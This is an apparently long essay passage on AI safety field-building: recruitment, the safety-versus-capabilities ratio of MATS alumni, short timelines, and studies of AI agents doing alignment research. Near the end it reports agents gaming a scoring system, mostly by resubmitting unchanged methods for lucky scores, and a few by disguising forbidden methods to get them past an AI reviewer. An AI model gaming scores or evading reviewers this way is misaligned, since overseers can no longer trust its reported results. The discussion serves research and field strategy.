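Caution can also hurt the groups that practice it. A member of ACS, a small research group, replied to Ngo that in early 2023 the group had noticed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem in writing. It did not publish the ideas and worked on theory instead. Nobody gave it credit for holding them back, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo became widely admired for his integrity when he left OpenAI, but he could earn that admiration only because he had worked there.

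The evidence for a decline in candour comes from the memories of people who were involved. No one surveyed people in 2015 about how freely they criticised funders and employers and then asked their successors the same questions.

### Outside review

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes the field's weaknesses to a lack of outside review, not to its size. Many safety researchers self-publish online, often on the forum LessWrong, because even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

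Funders, researchers and company staff are also often friends, partners or neighbours, which makes it easy to mistake a shared opinion for an established fact. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. They pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon had written most of the papers on scheming.

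Review inside companies can have a different bias. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers therefore avoided projects they did not think they could publish.

Peer review would not solve all of this, because computer scientists review papers unpaid and some now use ChatGPT to do it. The field was more isolated when it was smaller, because most academics dismissed it as a fringe concern. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Growth can make the field less insular if it brings in people with different training and social circles, but it helps much less if the newcomers all go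 through the same few fellowships and then work in the same few buildings.

Outside scrutiny has probably increased. For example, research on scheming has drawn critics, and outside groups have begun to assess some of OpenAI's unreleased models. Peer-reviewed output has probably grown too, since the number of AI safety papers rose elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. However, that count does not distinguish peer-reviewed papers from others or measure their quality.

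### The average and the best

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that most work in any field is useless and that it would be surprising if alignment were different. Leo Gao, a safety researcher, similarly replied to Wentworth that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in many fields, and that a few people do good work anyway. If most of a field's value comes from those few people, their number matters much more than the average quality of the field's work.

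Suppose a first-rate researcher produces 100 units of value a year and everyone else produces one. In a field of 50 people, two of them (one in 25) first-rate, the total is 248 units and the average is about five. The field then grows to 1,100 people, of whom 11 (one in 100) are first-rate. The average falls to about two, but the total rises to 2,189 units, nearly nine times as much. A critic who read papers at random would correctly conclude that average quality had fallen, even though the field was doing far more good.

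Growth can still reduce the amount of excellent work. If none of the 1,050 newcomers were first-rate, and the original two spent half their time supervising them and reading their papers, the field would produce half as much first-rate research as before. The best work is also harder to find in a large field. An extra fellowship place is therefore a reasonable gamble on finding someone exceptional, as long as it doesn't take up the time of a mentor who is already exceptional. Emergent misalignment and the other discoveries by people who joined after 2020 show that such gambles sometimes succeed.

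### Trainees who join capabilities work

Some recruits could do harm, whereas in the example the worst achieve little. Asya Bergal acknowledges in an appendix to her essay that field-building can misrepresent important ideas to large audiences, put off potential sympathisers, and give power to people who go on to damage the field. Her readers worried more that programmes train people who then help build more powerful AI.

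Ryan Kidd replied that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. He estimated that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 typical capabilities researchers, though he did not think a ratio of one to ten was unreasonable. In the earlier analysis of MATS alumni, 1.4 per cent worked in capabilities, or one for every 35 employed or interning in alignment and related research. Either a larger share now go into capabilities or the two analyses classified jobs differently.

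Kidd can accept so many alumni going into capabilities research because safety is a much smaller field. If there were 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, one more person would enlarge the safety field by 0.1 per cent, and it would take ten more to enlarge capabilities by as much. If equal percentage growth in the two fields does equal amounts of good and harm, a programme's good and harm would cancel out when it added ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If the safety field grew to 5,000 and capabilities did not grow, that number would fall from ten to two. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, MATS does net harm only if its average capabilities alumnus does more than eight times as much harm as its average safety alumnus does good. Net harm is even less likely because some of the capabilities alumni would have taken similar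 jobs without MATS.

However, averages can hide a very rare but very harmful case, such as an alumnus who discovers a much faster way to train powerful models. The ratio also depends on which jobs count as safety. Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning at the leading companies. If four of every eight alumni in safety jobs were actually advancing capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities alumni would be four to five. That is still far better than Kidd's break-even point, but anyone who thinks a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good would consider it net harmful.

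In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic wrote that 80,000 Hours should warn people who want safety careers about the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, instead of presenting both as places to work on safety.

### The founding of the AI companies

Another of Bergal's readers argued that, loosely speaking, early field-building led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader thought that if those companies count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

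Ngo's history adds detail to this argument. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, used human feedback to make language models follow instructions. Others joined a project to let models browse the internet, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of that project. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and convinced colleagues there that DeepMind was falling behind in language models, and in 2020 he helped start its first large one. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which described building its first assistant as a way to study alignment.

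It is much harder to say how much these people sped up AI. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo doubts this, because raters preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times as large trained by imitation. Beth Barnes of METR replied that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters. Ngo does not think language models depended on OpenAI, since cheaper computing would have made them possible elsewhere. He is also not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

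Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes. She thinks that without this movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less useful time to prepare. Habryka agreed that a fair account should count the benefits as broadly as the costs, but still found it plausible that the net effect was negative. He expects some programmes to be extremely good and others extremely bad. He thinks this depends mainly on whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening.

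Even if early field-building helped create the companies, a programme in 2026 is unlikely to have a comparable effect. Bergal expects new programmes to speed up AI far less than the early ones may have done, because so much money now enters AI for other reasons. Crowding therefore limits the harm a recruit can do as well as the good. In 2015 a persuasive engineer could help found one of the very few companies trying to build human-level AI. Most engineers who join such a company today add very little to what its thousands of other employees would have done without them.

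## How short timelines and AI researchers change the value of a newcomer

How much good or harm a recruit does also depends on how many years they have to work. Short timelines would reduce that number even if the field still had only 50 people, so their effect is separate from that of crowding, which lowers what each person adds in a year.

### Years left after training

A simple estimate of what a recruit contributes is

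yearly output × (years until the work stops mattering − years of training).

AI safety work might stop mattering because the danger has arrived or passed, or because AI systems do the job better. If that happens in 15 years, someone who trains for one year works for 14, and someone who trains for four years works for 11. The longer training is worthwhile if it makes a person at least 28 per cent more productive. If it happens in three years, someone who trains for one year works for two, but no gain in skill can justify a four-year course because the student would still be in training.

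The difference is larger when recruits recruit others. The table assumes that each person brings in one newcomer after every five years of work, and that each newcomer trains for as long as their recruiter did.

| Years of work from one recruit | 15 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| One year of training, no further recruits | 14 | 2 |
| One year of training, with further recruits | 27 | 2 |
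| Four years of training, no further recruits | 11 | 0 |
| Four years of training, with further recruits | 13 | 0 |

Over 15 years, recruits who train quickly nearly double their value by bringing in other people. Over three years, nobody works long enough to recruit anyone. The shorter horizon cuts the value of a one-year trainee sevenfold if you count only their own work, and more than 13-fold if you also count everyone who would have followed them. Ord's hundredfold return on early movement-building depended on decades of recruits bringing in more recruits.

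The effects of crowding and having less time multiply. If crowding has halved what a newcomer adds in a year and the newcomer has a seventh as many years to work, their total contribution is a fourteenth of what it was. But each year of work may be worth more if the danger is close, because fewer people will have had time to prepare for it.

Nobody knows how soon advanced AI will arrive, so a field-builder has to weigh several possible timelines. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research essay on software engineering, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, up from the author's earlier estimate of about 15 per cent. The essay warns that such guesses are unstable.

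As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will take over research in three years and a 70 per cent chance that it will do so in 15. A one-year trainee can then expect to work for 10.4 years and a four-year trainee for 7.7. If the longer training doubles a person's yearly output, it is still better unless a year of work in the short scenario is worth more than nine times as much as a year in the long one. If a year is worth the same in both, the one-year training is better only when the chance of the short scenario is above 80 per cent. Someone who thinks AI will probably take over research soon, but is far from certain, therefore still has a reason to fund some doctorates.

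Short training also loses less when the forecast is wrong. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if more time is left. Someone who trained for one year can go back and study if 15 years remain, whereas a doctoral student cannot recover the time already spent if only one year remains.

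Programmes also take time to set up. If a new fellowship takes a year to organise and a year to complete, its first fellows get one year of work out of three, half as much as fellows at an existing programme. An experienced security engineer who needs no training gets all three. Short timelines therefore favour expanding existing programmes and hiring mid-career people.

### Whether newcomers can catch up

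In March 2026 a reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that perhaps half of the people who started working seriously on AI safety in the following year would be below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning they would always lag behind the best AI systems at AI research. The reader expected AI to surpass top human experts in about 2028, and favored already putting less into the early stages of recruitment.

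An example with invented numbers shows why this affects newcomers most. Suppose AI systems can do research tasks that take a person eight hours, and this limit doubles every six months. A newcomer who starts with 16-hour tasks and doubles that length every year falls behind after one year. An established researcher who can manage three-month projects stays ahead for about three years, even without improving.

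If half of all recruits contributed nothing, each useful recruit would cost twice as much. BlueDot's 2022 course would have cost £15,000 instead of £7,500 for each career BlueDot claimed it added, which still looks cheap. The larger loss would come if AI systems also overtook the useful half after a few years.

When someone asked whether timelines should affect the choice between field-building and direct work, Bergal replied that she thought short timelines somewhat weakened the case for working with high school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another reader said this sometimes happened with high school students too.

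Her essay describes some people who entered the field quickly. Max Nadeau was a student at Harvard when someone he met at a retreat offered him a teaching assistant job at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He expected to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The job turned into an internship, and he now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving.

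How long a newcomer needs depends on when you start counting, though. Nadeau had already learned practical machine learning at university. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo within a year of joining MATS, but that was eight years after he first read about AI risk, and he had already done a master's degree and part of a doctorate in machine learning. Bergal's answer is most convincing for people who already have most of the skills they need. A year is probably too short for a student who still has to learn to program.

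Another reply was that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in what people know. The objector agreed, but argued that people who knew too little about AI safety would soon do little more than manage a group of AI agents, which another agent could do. A newcomer's value depends on how much the person and an AI system achieve together, compared with the system alone. If a model raises a beginner's test score from 20 to 80 but scores 90 by itself, an employer may still have no use for the beginner.

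The strongest reply was that most of the field's effect does not come from research. One reader thought the effect came mainly from helping people understand AI and what is at stake, and from building tools that could, for example, help countries or companies coordinate. The objector conceded that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but added that someone who could not contribute to research would still struggle to find mentors and collaborators. The other reader doubted that this would stop anyone from advising policymakers or writing for the public, and thought it would be good if fewer recruits went to AI companies.

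This concession applies to only part of current field-building, because far more people go through research fellowships than through fellowships for other kinds of work. Policy recruits are also short of time, since a law can take years to draft, pass and enforce. Someone who starts learning about lawmaking with three years left may see very little legislation take effect.

### What automated researchers can do

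How soon AI systems overtake junior researchers depends on the kind of research. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults in language models to correct, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and compliance with jailbreaks.

Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in a small open model. They started from other agents' survey of earlier research. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or use the test questions.

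Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests per fault, measuring how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any value is zero, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

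The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large and in an automated audit, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

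Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the best would still score about five points above the average. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, but a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

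Another result from the study is worse news for newcomers who hope to supply ideas. Thirty new runs that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same earlier research, so this shows only that one more human idea added little to it. The agents relied heavily on that research. Almost all of their methods for reducing flattery built on one paper from 2023, and their methods for jailbreaks used the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in their MATS project. In one run without the literature survey, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap on flattery instead of 29 per cent.

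A smaller experiment more closely resembled the work of an AI company's safety team. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose its training data, and the result covers only those ten faults.

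AI agents did much worse when nobody could give them a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but could not make substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach, though they are also unusually well placed to tell whether the agents understood the question.

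The two studies are consistent. Agents can try hundreds of methods and use a score to pick the best, but they struggle when they have to decide what counts as progress. The essay from Redwood Research makes a similar distinction. Its author expected that during 2026 AI would become much better at large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Junior researchers often get such tasks because a supervisor can check the work quickly.

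### Junior researchers and judges

Cheap AI labour can replace a recruit or make the recruit's work more valuable. For example, a group might have five junior researchers, who each produce one result a month, and one senior researcher, who can check ten results a month. Hiring another junior would add one checked result a month, while hiring another senior would add none. If the group then bought AI agents that produce 100 results a month, another junior would add nothing, because the senior would already have more results than they could check, but another senior would add ten checked results a month.

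Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. Under this arrangement, someone who discovers a new fault and finds a good way to measure it becomes more valuable. For example, once somebody had discovered emergent misalignment and built tests for it, agents could try 150 remedies in two days.

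The tests would have to be good. Agents that worked towards only one test did not find a method that also worked on others. Ren and colleagues found that many safety tests mainly measure general ability, and relying on such a test could misdirect all 150 attempts.

Much safety research has no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Suppose the decision to release a model depends on 20 research results, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing an undetected error. The chance that at least one is wrong is 64 per cent. A reviewer who catches half of these errors lowers it to 40 per cent. Both figures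 assume that the errors are unrelated. If all 20 results rest on the same mistaken assumption, a reviewer who checks each result separately may not notice it.

Reviewers also have to look for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few agents disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. The reviewer and the system that later caught the cheating were both AI models, so AI agents already do some of the judging.

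The demand for judges helps only those beginners who can see what is wrong with an agent's paper. The rest are no more useful as reviewers than as researchers. For now, AI labour therefore probably adds most to the value of experienced people, who were already the hardest to find. But some people in training already direct AI researchers instead of competing with them. Chen, the study's lead author, for example, was on Anthropic's fellowship.

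People may not keep their advantage in designing tests either. Chen and colleagues propose building one system that predicts which faults a new model will have and another that turns a few examples of a fault into a test. Agents may lose some of their speed when studying faults that appear only after a model has worked for days, because each experiment takes much longer. If computing time limits the number of experiments, another junior researcher or agent adds little, and the field gains more from someone who can tell which experiments are worth running.

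Most people learn to judge research by doing it, badly at first, while someone more experienced corrects them. If AI agents take over the simpler projects, organisations have less reason to offer juniors that practice. On a three-year timeline this would do the field little harm, since few of today's beginners would have become good judges in time. On a 15-year timeline, it could leave nobody to replace the people who now check the work. A fellowship could prepare for both possibilities by having fellows spend their time designing tests and looking for mistakes in agents' work.
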